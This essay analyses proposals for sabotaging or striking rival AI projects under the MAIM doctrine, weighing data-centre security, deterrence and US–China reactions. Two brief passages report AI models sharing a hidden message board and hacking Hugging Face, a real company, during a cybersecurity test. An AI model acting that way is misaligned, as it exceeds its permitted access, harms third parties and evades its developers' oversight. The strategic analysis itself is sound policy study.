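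In terms of the strike condition, American officials thought D was modest and C was high. They also had reason to doubt s. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but debris from the test showed that China had used enriched uranium, so an attack on a suspected plutonium plant might barely have delayed the bomb. In 1969, during border fighting with China, the Soviet Union considered a similar attack, and a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react, but the Soviet Union did not go ahead either.

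Israel made the opposite decision about Iraq. On 7 June 1981 its aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad, which France had supplied. Israeli leaders feared for their country's survival, and Iraq, at war with Iran, could do little to retaliate. The UN Security Council condemned the attack unanimously, but the consequences for Israel were fairly minor.

The attack was less successful than it first seemed. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who studied Iraqi sources, found that it led Saddam Hussein to begin a larger and more secret effort to enrich uranium. That programme ended only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War and the UN inspections that followed. An AI project could respond similarly, moving from a few large data centres to sites that are harder to find.

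Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, was a less risky kind of attack. It reached the Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz and changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. It probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009. The attack caused no war, and the attackers never had to admit responsibility, but they gained only a limited delay. Iran replaced the centrifuges within months and went on to expand enrichment.

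Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that a state was more likely to do so when it had fought the other before, when their foreign policies diverged widely, and when the country seeking the bomb was highly autocratic. The United States and China fought each other in Korea and now disagree about a great deal. But the finding about autocracy suggests that an American attack on a Chinese project is more likely than the reverse, and Stokes's proposal points in the same direction.

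Attacks on nuclear programmes have been rare. About 30 countries have explored or pursued nuclear weapons. Since 1945, other governments have bombed nuclear facilities in about one in ten of them to set back a suspected weapons programme: Iraq, Syria in 2007, and Iran, which Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. None of the ten countries that built nuclear weapons suffered such a strike before it had its first bomb. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union even when it was the only nuclear power, from 1945 to 1949.

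The record is even more reassuring for a conflict between the United States and China, because both have nuclear weapons. Iraq, Syria and Iran had none when other states bombed them, and no government has openly attacked a nuclear-armed state in peacetime to set back its weapons programme.

These base rates are a limited guide to AI. They count open attacks, while successful covert sabotage may never become public. They also come from programmes that would have given a country its own deterrent. A rival that expected superintelligence to make everyone else's deterrent useless would have more reason to attack than the United States had in 1964. History is therefore good evidence against an early missile strike on an American data centre, but weak evidence against sabotage or an attack by a government convinced it was about to lose its nuclear deterrent.

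A country could also attack data centres in a war that has nothing to do with a race for AGI. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Mueller had warned that in a war over Taiwan, for example, either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or pressure its government.

### What American players did about a Chinese AGI programme

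RAND has also tested how people might react in such a crisis. In its two-hour "Day After AGI" exercises, policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders play advisers to the president of the United States, with someone playing the national security adviser. Rich Girven of RAND reports that the team ran 52 exercises over about a year, using nine scenarios, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours.

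*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called "Two Moonshots". Players first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted direct government support.

The players spent much of their time considering whether to believe these claims. They doubted they could judge China's timetable or the company's announcement, and wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly. Many of their proposals, such as capital investment, looser energy regulation and access to sensitive or even classified data, would help American companies move faster. The report's main findings do not include a recommendation to attack the Chinese programme.

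The players' advice depended on what they already believed about AGI. Those who thought it would give the first country a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its usual procedures. They were readier to consider measures that could make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China down or speed up the United States. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with China.

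The exercises support Mueller's emphasis on beliefs. Given the same intelligence reports, some players favoured confrontation and others an agreement, depending largely on how decisive they expected AGI to be and how much they feared losing control of it. But six short exercises can't give a probability of attack, and Girven says the series is meant to help governments prepare, not to predict what they will do. The roles were also the reverse of those in MAIM's main example, since the players were Americans reacting to a Chinese programme.

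## First reply: protect the project so that sabotage fails

A government that wants to build superintelligence first could try to convince its rivals that an attack on the project would achieve little. In the strike condition, this means lowering s, the share of the danger that an attack would remove. The security this requires would also make it harder for China to steal American models, so supporters of a national project have reason to want it even if they doubt that anyone would bomb a data centre. American AI companies would have to change a great deal to provide it.

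### What Gladstone AI found

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI spent a year investigating these weaknesses for *America's Superintelligence Project*, which they published in April 2025. They interviewed more than 100 people, including intelligence officers, laboratory researchers and data-centre builders, and in November 2024 they toured a data centre with former special forces operators. One operator thought an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key part of a site like this. The head of security said repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. The Harrises redacted the method, so outsiders can't check the claim, but they say changes costing a few hundred thousand dollars would protect a $2 billion facility against such an attack.

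Other weaknesses would take much longer to fix. Some power and cooling equipment has a waiting list of several years, and some of it comes only from China. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70% of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server and keep running when it is switched off. An attacker who tampered with these chips could interfere with the server. A former intelligence official told the Harrises that the only sure defence was to control every component from the mine to its installation.

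A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that together would have let someone copy the company's most valuable model unnoticed. By his account, the company knew about the flaws for months without fixing them.

Much of this evidence comes from anonymous interviews. But Hendrycks and colleagues agree that American projects are badly exposed, even though they draw nearly the opposite policy conclusion.

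### What a protected project would require

The Harrises measure security on a scale from a 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights. Level 4 should withstand most ordinary operations by the best state hackers, and level 5 their governments' highest-priority operations. One expert told the Harrises that reaching level 4 would take at least 18 months to two years and a massive investment, so a company that started in April 2025 could be finishing about now. Level 5 would almost certainly require new data centres.

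Like Hendrycks and colleagues, the Harrises would build these data centres far from cities, partly because spies would find it harder to watch them there. Builders would keep the servers away from the walls, because electronic equipment gives off signals from which an eavesdropper can reconstruct information. The project would also need American suppliers for transformers, cooling equipment and chip packaging (the step that joins processors to memory), and moving that production home would take years.

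Staff would have to accept intrusive background checks, monitoring of their communications and inspections of their phones. This level of security conflicts with the project's need for talented researchers. A senior researcher at a leading laboratory said that well over half of its researchers were born abroad and that many were Chinese nationals. The Harrises warn that Beijing can pressure people through relatives in China, but they also want the project to hire foreign researchers. They propose a faster and more thorough vetting system.

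Aschenbrenner had made similar demands a year earlier in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He wants data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like the most secure military bases. Researchers would work in rooms built for classified material, and the National Security Agency would regularly test security by trying to break in. He cites an expert who thought that even if a company ran a crash security programme, China could probably still steal the weights if it made the theft its top priority. The expert thought only something close to a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10%. This is one of the better arguments for state control, since a company can't threaten to imprison employees who leak its secrets.

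Aschenbrenner accepts that strict security slows research. He argues that a 10% slowdown might ruin a company competing with other American companies, but that the country would still gain from the security, because 90% of the usual progress is worth more than full progress that China copies immediately.

He is mostly worried about theft. Measures against theft may do little against sabotage, and vice versa, because a thief has to get the weights out of the building and a saboteur only has to stop the building from working. But the Harrises argue that a developer in a race needs protection against both. If a rival wrecks its secure data centre, the developer must either stop work or move the model to a less secure site, where the rival can steal it more easily.

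### Why MAIM's supporters think defence is impractical

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect its project in time. They estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as one on the surface and cost several hundred billion dollars. The cost is a weaker objection now that private companies invest similar sums every year.

Time is a bigger obstacle to building underground. If a surface site takes 18 months, an underground one would take four and a half to seven and a half years. A project that broke ground in January 2027 would open between mid-2031 and mid-2034, but Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence in 2030. Hendrycks and Khoja add that large data centres are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat.

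Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that a rival could sabotage the site during construction, and that the surrounding rock would not protect it from insiders. An engineer with access could still damage a training run. The site would probably also depend on power lines and cooling equipment at the surface.

These objections are strongest against a plan to survive missiles. A government worried mainly about hackers could disconnect its servers and vet its staff. That would still take a year or two and slow research, but it is much more realistic than moving the industry underground.

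### Security that alarms a rival

Fortifying a project could also make an attack more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues compare fortification to the missile defences that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited. When the Soviet Union began building a missile defence around Moscow in the 1960s, the United States responded partly by developing missiles that carried several warheads each.

An underground data centre could have a similar effect. China could attack it fairly easily during construction but would find it much harder afterwards, so it would have to decide early whether to do so, when it had the least evidence about what the site was for. Hendrycks and Khoja think that if a state hardened its project, refused to negotiate and ignored milder sabotage, its rivals would have ample confirmation that the state was hostile.

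The comparison works less well for ordinary security. A missile defence only stops missiles, whereas a secure laboratory also keeps dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists, which China should want too. In principle, the two governments could agree on enough security to stop criminals but not foreign intelligence services, roughly level 3 on RAND's scale. Intelligence officials told the Harrises that security can't be divided this way in practice. Some criminal and terrorist groups are trained or backed by states, so stopping them takes many of the measures in levels 4 and 5. This is a problem for MAIM, whose supporters want to keep models from terrorists while leaving projects open to sabotage by states.

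The treaty also relied on satellites that could count radars and launchers, but satellites can't show whether a company has vetted its staff or disconnected its servers. Such measures are less likely to alarm China, but they can't deter an attack if China doesn't know about them. To deter one, the United States would have to reveal something about its defences, and a detailed account would help an attacker.

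### What a rival can see

A national project could not hide its buildings. Everyone the Harrises asked, from intelligence officers to energy specialists, agreed that its power use would reveal it. They think a single site could draw three to five gigawatts, enough to power Utah. Dividing the work among several states would make each site less conspicuous, but intelligence specialists warned that the communication links between sites would be too vulnerable.

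China would find it much harder to learn what the computers were doing. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, made this his main objection to MAIM in an article for AI Frontiers in August 2025. Governments can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm or a way to learn from less data could matter just as much, and satellites can't detect either. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations, although the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years.

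Arnold adds that progress may come in jumps too sudden for a rival to understand in time. A rival would also have to watch many laboratories, some with several sites. Its spying could itself cause a crisis, since an agent who reports on a project's progress can also steal its methods. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions the common assumption that great powers will recognise the threshold of superintelligence before anyone crosses it.

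The most important work may happen inside a company before it releases anything. Even the company may not know everything that goes on there, and a foreign intelligence service would have trouble learning more from outside. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI spent months training models that had access to what was in effect a shared message board. OpenAI discovered this only after its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

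A rival could miss a dangerous site or attack a harmless one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has ten large data centres and that one of them is running an intelligence recursion. A foreign intelligence service recognises a dangerous site 90% of the time but mistakes a harmless site for a dangerous one 20% of the time. On average, its target list would contain 0.9 dangerous sites and 1.8 harmless ones, so two-thirds of its targets would be harmless. It would still have a 10% chance of missing the recursion. If it acted on weaker evidence, it would miss fewer recursions but attack more ordinary businesses.

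Arnold says American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it was close to superintelligence. Or they might miss a new model design and do nothing while China pulled ahead. He thinks uncertainty could also push either side to attack first, for fear that the other will strike on a false alarm.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they consider this a problem with any race to superintelligence. They propose more openness, including inspections by AI and ways to verify where chips are. Arnold had already objected that AI-assisted verification doesn't exist yet and might arrive too late.

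Their answer works well against supporters of a national project, who would face the same misunderstandings and probably add to them through secrecy. It works less well as a defence of MAIM, because states that follow MAIM have to choose which projects to sabotage, and so depend more on good intelligence than states that leave each other's projects alone.

Inspections can also expose one side's secrets in the course of reassuring the other, as Daley (2026) describes in *Proving the Negative*. In early 1963 Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Khrushchev offered three. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that required such inspections. Daley thinks the United States and China might accept limited monitoring of AI if neither expects a temporary lead to last. The leading country would have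 little reason to agree if it expected a decisive and lasting advantage, which is what Aschenbrenner wants from a national project.

### Whether AI favours the attacker or the defender

Events in 2026 have made sabotage easier to imagine. In official tests, the best AI models have taken over simulated company networks without human help, although nobody was actively defending those networks. In the Hugging Face incident, models attacked a real company without any government ordering it. Theft is an older problem. Before 2025, people inside leading laboratories told the Harrises that foreign states were regularly stealing model weights.

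Iran's bombing of Amazon data centres in the Gulf showed that a state at war may target them. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that overseas sites may attract more adversaries who want to harm a rival. But the Gulf sites were close to Iran, and China would find it much harder to hit a data centre in the middle of the United States. The bombing is therefore a better reason to avoid building a national project abroad than to expect that one at home would be destroyed.

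AI that is good at hacking helps both attackers and developers. An attacker can search many systems and may need only one flaw. A developer can search its own software first, and it knows that software better. If the developer is ahead in AI, it can also search with a stronger model. Given how far recent open models trail in cyber skills, a leading American laboratory might have four to seven months to find and repair a flaw before a Chinese model could find it. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, adds that cyberattacks on important infrastructure often work only once, because the victim fixes the flaw and may then disconnect its most sensitive computers.

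AI probably gives a leading developer an advantage in defending its software, as long as the developer fixes the flaws it finds. The case of the two flaws at OpenAI suggests it might not. The advantage is much smaller against insiders, doctored hardware and physical attacks. A software update can't replace a wrecked transformer, and a developer that finds a suspicious component still needs a trustworthy replacement. A rival that failed to hack the project could turn to these methods, though they are slower or more dangerous for it.

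### What a six-month delay is worth

How much a delay helps the attacker depends on how far ahead the victim was. If China is four months behind and an attack stops the American project for six months, while China keeps working at its usual speed, China ends up two months ahead. If China had started 24 months behind, the same attack would leave the United States 18 months ahead, and China would have risked a war without changing who finishes first.

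Protection also shortens the lead by slowing the project down. At 90% of its normal speed, a project would need almost 27 months to do 24 months' work. A leader with a four-month advantage would lose about two-thirds of it. The delay would matter much less to a leader with a two-year advantage, but that leader would also have less need for protection, because it would have less to fear from an attack that set it back six months.

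Theft can erase even a long lead. Some of the security specialists the Harrises interviewed think China will most likely wait until an American laboratory is close to superintelligence, steal its model and then sabotage the laboratory. If the theft erased a 24-month lead, sabotage that delayed the laboratory by six months would put China six months ahead, provided it had enough chips to use the stolen model. That delay would matter much less if the laboratory had protected its weights.

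Large military attacks would probably cause longer but not indefinite delays. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* models what would happen if one country destroyed much of the other's AI computing power. Destroying 90% of the existing chips has little effect, because the victim receives more new chips every year. Attacks on chip factories cause a much longer delay, but they work best early, when there is little evidence that AI is dangerous enough to justify them. The model suggests a delay of roughly one to five years, and never more than three for attacks in the last year before superintelligence.

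The victim could recover much of this time by giving 90% of its remaining chips to its leading developer. An attack on chip supplies alone might speed that developer up, if it frightened the government into concentrating the country's computing power. China would also have to hit dozens of targets, most of them far from its forces. The analysis assumes that the victim keeps racing whatever the consequences, and it covers only attacks on computing hardware, so it may underestimate what a wider campaign could do.

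If the analysis is roughly right, spare capacity may protect a project better than hardened buildings. That counts against putting a national project on one large site, which would be easier to guard but would give China a single target. Several companies with many data centres would be harder to stop, and the government could still pool their chips after an attack. But even a one-year delay is longer than the present American lead, so a project with spare capacity might survive an attack and still lose its lead, unless the United States set China back as well.

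The Harrises want security good enough to show who was behind an attack, so that the United States could credibly threaten to retaliate. They don't expect any defenses to be impenetrable.

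## Second reply: deter the saboteur, or be the only one who sabotages

China might be able to wreck an American training run but decide not to because the United States could retaliate. In the strike condition, a threat of retaliation raises C, the expected cost of attacking. Some critics of MAIM doubt that China could credibly threaten sabotage at all, since a war with a nuclear power could be worse than falling behind in AI.

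Other American analysts favour one-sided sabotage, in which the United States would keep its lead and prepare to stop any Chinese project that caught up. A supporter of a national project may like the idea of both deterring Chinese sabotage and sabotaging Chinese projects, but the two are hard to combine. If fear of nuclear war would keep China from attacking American data centres, it should also keep the United States from attacking Chinese ones.

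### Why China might not carry out the threat

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney write in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence depends on seven conditions. Each side can recognise a nuclear attack, see it coming and tell who launched it. Its own missiles would survive the attack and almost certainly get through. The weapons don't launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM clearly lacks four of these conditions. Nobody has agreed which AI project would justify an attack, rivals may not see such a project coming, a victim may not know who attacked it, and governments don't yet think in these terms. Wildeford and Delaney are unsure about the other three. They credit some of these points to *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary on *Superintelligence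 Strategy*.

Wildeford and Delaney's point about escalation is a stronger objection to MAIM than the list. A state that sabotages an AI project gives its victim a reason to retaliate, and the victim still has all its missiles. They cite the Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. The review referred to attacks on targets such as civilian infrastructure and nuclear command systems. A ruined training run at a private company might not qualify, but Chinese leaders could not be sure of that.

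A threat of nuclear retaliation is believable partly because a country that has already suffered a nuclear attack has little left to protect. A country considering sabotage, by contrast, would have to act while its own cities were intact, to prevent a harm that might never come. Its leaders could reasonably prefer some risk of American domination to some risk of nuclear war.

The cost of an attack, C, depends on the method. It is the direct cost of the operation plus the chance that the victim punishes the attacker multiplied by the attacker's loss from that punishment. The table below uses the earlier worked example, in which the project's total danger to the rival is 60. The other numbers are again invented.

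| Method | Share of danger removed (s) | Gain | Direct cost | Chance of punishment | Loss if punished | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 0.15 | 9 | 1 | 30% | 15 | 5.5 |
| Overt cyberattack | 0.3 | 18 | 2 | 90% | 20 | 20 |
| Missile strike | 0.6 | 36 | 5 | 100% | 80 | 85 |

Only covert sabotage is worthwhile here. The missile strike removes four times as much of the danger but brings about 15 times as much loss. The strike becomes worthwhile if the rival is nearly certain that the project will succeed. With p at 0.9 and r at 0.2, the total danger rises to 150, and the strike gains 90 for a loss of 85. Doubts about China's willingness to attack are therefore most reasonable while superintelligence looks distant. They are less reassuring in the last months before it arrives, if China can tell that those are the last months.

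### Covert sabotage, where the victim may not know whom to blame

Wildeford and Delaney expect AI to make attackers harder to identify, since an advanced system could imitate another country's coding style and communication patterns. They count this against MAIM, but it is mostly a problem for the state that wants to deter sabotage, because it can't punish an attacker it can't identify. Hendrycks and Khoja have the stronger argument here, since MAIM works mainly by denial, which doesn't depend on knowing who the attacker is.

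The United States could try to make up for uncertain attribution by threatening harsher punishment. If it raised the loss from punishment in the table from 15 to 40, China's expected loss from covert sabotage would rise to 13, and the attack would no longer be worthwhile. But China would have to believe the threat. If it thought there was only an even chance that Washington would follow through after identifying the attacker, its expected loss would be 7, and sabotage would be worthwhile again.

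Wildeford and Delaney sketch a policy of this kind as an alternative to accepting MAIM. The United States would commit in advance to massive retaliation, harden its projects, and make it hard for China to judge their progress or know where to strike. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm agreements on red lines. It would also leave a decisive American victory possible.

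The threat of massive retaliation is also hard to believe, because an American president would gain little by starting a war over a ruined training run, perhaps without being certain who sabotaged it. Hiding the project's progress could backfire. China would find it harder to choose a target, but it might assume that the project was further along than it was, and so have more reason to attack.

Covert sabotage also requires less certainty about the danger of superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that Chinese leaders will recognise this danger with enough confidence to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies don't need much excuse to spy on a rival's AI, and that preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is part of a cyber command's job even when the stakes are low. This is a good answer for small operations but not for a missile strike, which would need approval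 from leaders confident enough in the danger to risk a war.

A reader who defended MAIM in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's essay said that stealing a model's weights is arguably a maiming attack too, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. If so, American developers already face a mild form of maiming, and the threat of nuclear war has not stopped it.

### Physical attack, where the victim would know

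A missile strike would leave little doubt about who was responsible. The Modern War Institute notes in an article on data-centre warfare that most American and Chinese data centres are inside their own countries, which gives them some protection from all but the most aggressive attacks.

Hendrycks and Khoja think critics are wrong to hold MAIM to the standards of nuclear deterrence, which has worked despite strained assumptions. They think a better comparison is the American effort to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. That comparison fits MAIM's purpose, since both involve disrupting a programme before it is complete. It is much less useful for judging whether MAIM's threat is credible, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

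China could also slow an American project without hitting American soil. Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. But the most valuable target would be chip production in Taiwan, and an attack there could still bring the United States into a war.

MAIM's supporters have a stronger argument, which is that a threat can work even if nobody would deliberately carry it out in full. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, described "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state takes a step that might lead to a war neither side wants, and the other side backs down because of that risk. China could begin with minor sabotage and let the danger grow with each escalation, without having to threaten to destroy every American data centre.

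The United States could also answer each act of sabotage with a slightly more dangerous one, and the outcome would then depend on which government was more willing to continue. China would probably be very willing if it expected to lose its nuclear deterrent. But an American government that believed it was months from superintelligence would also be reluctant to stop, especially if it expected its new AI to win the contest. Schelling's argument therefore makes MAIM more credible but not much safer.

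### Red lines and premature attacks

China has not said which American project it would attack, so the United States could mistake a serious warning for a bluff. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an intelligence recursion, but this would help only if China adopted that line and said so.

Vague threats can deter too, as Hendrycks and Khoja's example of the American power grid suggests. But that example rests on hints from American generals that they might answer a very destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney cite nearly the same threat as a reason for China not to sabotage American AI. If the threat is as effective as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, it could weaken the Chinese half of MAIM.

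They could answer that a data centre is not a power grid and that China could keep its sabotage well below the level that would provoke a nuclear response. That is plausible, but MAIM would then rest mainly on limited attacks, which might not be enough to stop a determined American project.

Rehman and colleagues also worry that a state would attack too early after misjudging a rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja rightly answer that any race carries this danger. But a declared policy of sabotage adds some pressure to attack. A government that has promised to stop a recursion may fear that its later threats will look empty if it does nothing about ambiguous evidence of one.

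Attitudes to these attacks would also have to change. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments treat AI training as normal and legitimate, and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. There is little sign so far in public debate of the shift in norms that Hendrycks and Khoja expect, as the response to an American proposal in September 2026 showed.

### The critics' own preferences

People can doubt that MAIM would work without wanting American dominance. Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, who both helped write the RAND commentary, have each since proposed ways to make a race less dangerous. Mazarr's essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint and reassurance over threats of preventive war, and Frelinger and Mueller want to make the American AI industry resilient enough to deter an attack.

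Wildeford and Delaney say they don't know whether the United States should accept MAIM, though they think many actions in *Superintelligence Strategy* are worth taking, particularly on nonproliferation and competitiveness. If the United States did accept MAIM, it might negotiate a treaty with China and even agree to leave its AI facilities vulnerable. They warn that this would preserve the present balance of power and give up a chance to make the world more liberal and democratic.

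They also expect domestic politics to distort the decision. Opponents could accuse a president who negotiated under threat of giving in to blackmail, even if the deal served the country. Fear of war could also push a president into a settlement the country would have been better off refusing. Either possibility makes the effect of a Chinese threat harder to predict, because China can't be sure Washington will respond rationally.

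### Stokes's plan for a Chinese breakthrough

Jacob Stokes worked on national security in the Obama administration and is now deputy director of the Indo-Pacific programme at CNAS. His report *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026, deals with the possibility that China gets close to AGI first, though he doesn't predict that it will. He thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that it doesn't guide Chinese developers the way it guides Silicon Valley, and might never do so.

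Stokes divides the competition into four phases: both countries pursue AGI, one comes close, one has it alone, and both have it. Officials would face different choices in each phase, but they might not know which phase they were in, because AGI may not arrive at a clear or observable moment.

The country that is behind could respond with diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks or military force. In a passage quoted in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026), Stokes writes that a "laggard state" might sabotage the leader's AGI by infiltrating or hacking its facilities. He thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. According to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, an article on the French technology site Developpez.com, he notes that conventional weapons can destroy data centres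 but considers military strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

This ranking supports the view that covert sabotage is a more credible threat than bombing. It also leaves Washington with the same trade-off China would face under MAIM. The options least likely to start a war may also be least likely to stop a well-protected project.

Most of Stokes's nine recommendations concern preparation. He wants the government to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems, and to run an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. If China succeeded anyway, he wants American agencies to be ready to reverse engineer or steal the technology, though he concedes that they have not been organised for that kind of technological espionage for decades. He also wants diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI.

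At an online event on 3 September, he said the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other bodies should begin working out what intelligence they would need before taking extreme measures. They would also have to decide which facilities to attack and with which weapons.

Stokes's own view that AGI would not automatically bring dominance weakens the case for a strike. If Stokes is right, a Chinese lead would be much less dangerous than the strategic monopoly that Hendrycks and colleagues want to prevent, and a war to stop it would be harder to justify. Stokes could reply that officials need a plan because nobody knows how much power AGI will bring. That uncertainty is a good reason to hold an exercise, but it doesn't justify bombing a data centre before the technology exists.

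AGI is also a difficult threshold to enforce, because the term is vague and its arrival may be hard to observe. China could cross the American threshold without knowing it, or the United States could attack a project that was far from reaching it.

### How the press and the two countries reacted

None of the report's nine recommendations calls for a strike, but Stokes does want officials to consider strikes if China comes close to AGI, including before it has a finished system. Some coverage presented the report's options as a recommendation to attack, including OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents.

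The Chinese-language news site 华侨网 also changed Stokes's comparison with nuclear weapons. Stokes said that officials should learn how AI works and base policy on that understanding, as their predecessors had done with nuclear weapons. The site instead compared the strikes themselves to the way earlier policymakers understood nuclear weapons, which makes the plan sound closer to nuclear strategy than it was.

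William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, called US attacks on data centres over how China might use them in future "the height of recklessness". He warned that they could start a war between two nuclear powers. Wildeford and Delaney raise a similar objection to Chinese sabotage.

Chinese commentators responded angrily. The news site Guancha accused the report of using a technology that doesn't yet exist to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. The commentary on 华侨网 acknowledged that a think-tank report is not American policy, but objected that open discussion of strikes creates a hostile atmosphere. A Kankan News (看看新闻) report featuring Peng Jiahao, a researcher at an AI institute in Shanghai, attributed the talk of strikes to American anxiety in its headline.

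Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-run *Global Times*, made the most specific threat. According to 愛傳媒's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), Hu wrote that China should treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war and respond by hitting American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific and extending its retaliation to the American mainland. He also urged China to keep building up its nuclear forces. Hu said he didn't want a war and hoped the prospect of such losses would deter one.

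Hu no longer runs the paper, and his threats are not Chinese policy, but they show how quickly an American plan for one-sided sabotage could become mutual. He proposes raising C for the United States, just as Wildeford and Delaney suggest the United States could do to China. His list of targets includes American data centres, so a strike meant to preserve an American lead could end with both countries losing part of their AI industry.

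The dispute arose while the American and Chinese governments were preparing their first formal talks on AI safety, after Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed AI in Beijing in May. Stokes supports such talks, but Chinese negotiators would have reason to wonder whether information they shared about their data centres might help American planners choose targets.

### If Washington would strike, why wouldn't Beijing?

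Supporters of one-sided sabotage concede an important part of the argument for MAIM, the point that a great power might attack a rival's AI project to avoid living under the rival's dominance. Beijing has the same motive when the American project is ahead. Stokes's term "laggard state" fits either country, and China is the laggard today.

A supporter of one-sided sabotage could point out that China is still some months behind the United States in capability. Yusuf Mahmood told the House select committee on China in April 2026 that China's successes should increasingly be seen in the context of a state-backed campaign to steal American technology. If so, the United States may be able to keep its lead by stopping the theft, without attacking anything. But theft explains only part of China's progress. Kyle Chan testified to the same committee that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had developed new model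 designs that need much less computing power and memory. Chinese engineers would still know how to build these designs after an attack on their data centres.

A lead in AI also does little to make one-sided sabotage safe. It may help the United States hack Chinese laboratories and protect its own, which would raise s for American attacks and lower it for Chinese ones. But until it can also neutralise China's nuclear weapons, an American president considering a missile strike faces roughly the same danger that is supposed to deter China. And if AI did give the United States a way to neutralise those weapons, China would have had a strong reason to attack beforehand.

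The other answer is that the two governments have different intentions. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments. It warns that these governments could use powerful AI to repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale and change the balance of power. This is a serious moral reason to prefer an American lead. Someone who accepts it can consistently think an American attack would be justified and a Chinese one would not.

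China might still attack even if American and Chinese intentions differ. Hendrycks and Khoja write that American promises to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia, and Chinese leaders are unlikely to be more trusting. They might see America's democratic aims as part of the threat, since using AI to make the world more democratic could endanger the Communist Party's rule. The difference in intentions affects which country outsiders would want to win, but it affects Beijing's decision only if Beijing believes the United States would leave it secure.

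Even the companion essay to *Superintelligence Strategy* in TIME blurs the distinction between mutual and one-sided sabotage. It describes MAIM as a way to "maintain strategic advantage" and restrict rivals' ambitions, and it calls for stronger American cyberattack capabilities. Stokes could agree with all of that. MAIM differs from his approach because it also requires Washington to accept that China may sabotage an American bid for monopoly. If the United States adopted the threat without that restraint, China would have the fear that MAIM relies on but would lose its main reason to hold back.

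If neither country is willing to bomb the other's data centres, both can still use covert sabotage. The United States might be better at it, but would struggle to remain the only one doing it. Both governments would then be on the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder, and neither would have agreed to stop short of a monopoly.

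## Third reply: make an American lead acceptable to rivals

China would have less reason to sabotage American AI if losing the race did it little harm. In the strike condition, this means lowering D, the rival's loss if another state dominates it. The United States would keep its lead, but China would get enough security and prosperity in return that it would rather accept the lead than risk a war over it.

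Reassurance makes every kind of attack less attractive, which neither fortified data centres nor threats of retaliation can do. But D has to fall a long way before attacks stop being worthwhile. In the worked example, D starts at 100, and an attack that removes half the danger brings the attacker losses of 20. That attack is worthwhile until D drops below about 33. The covert sabotage in the earlier table brings such small losses that D would have to drop below about 22. China would also still fear an American accident, because a generous offer does nothing to keep an AI under control.

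### Amodei's case for a democratic lead

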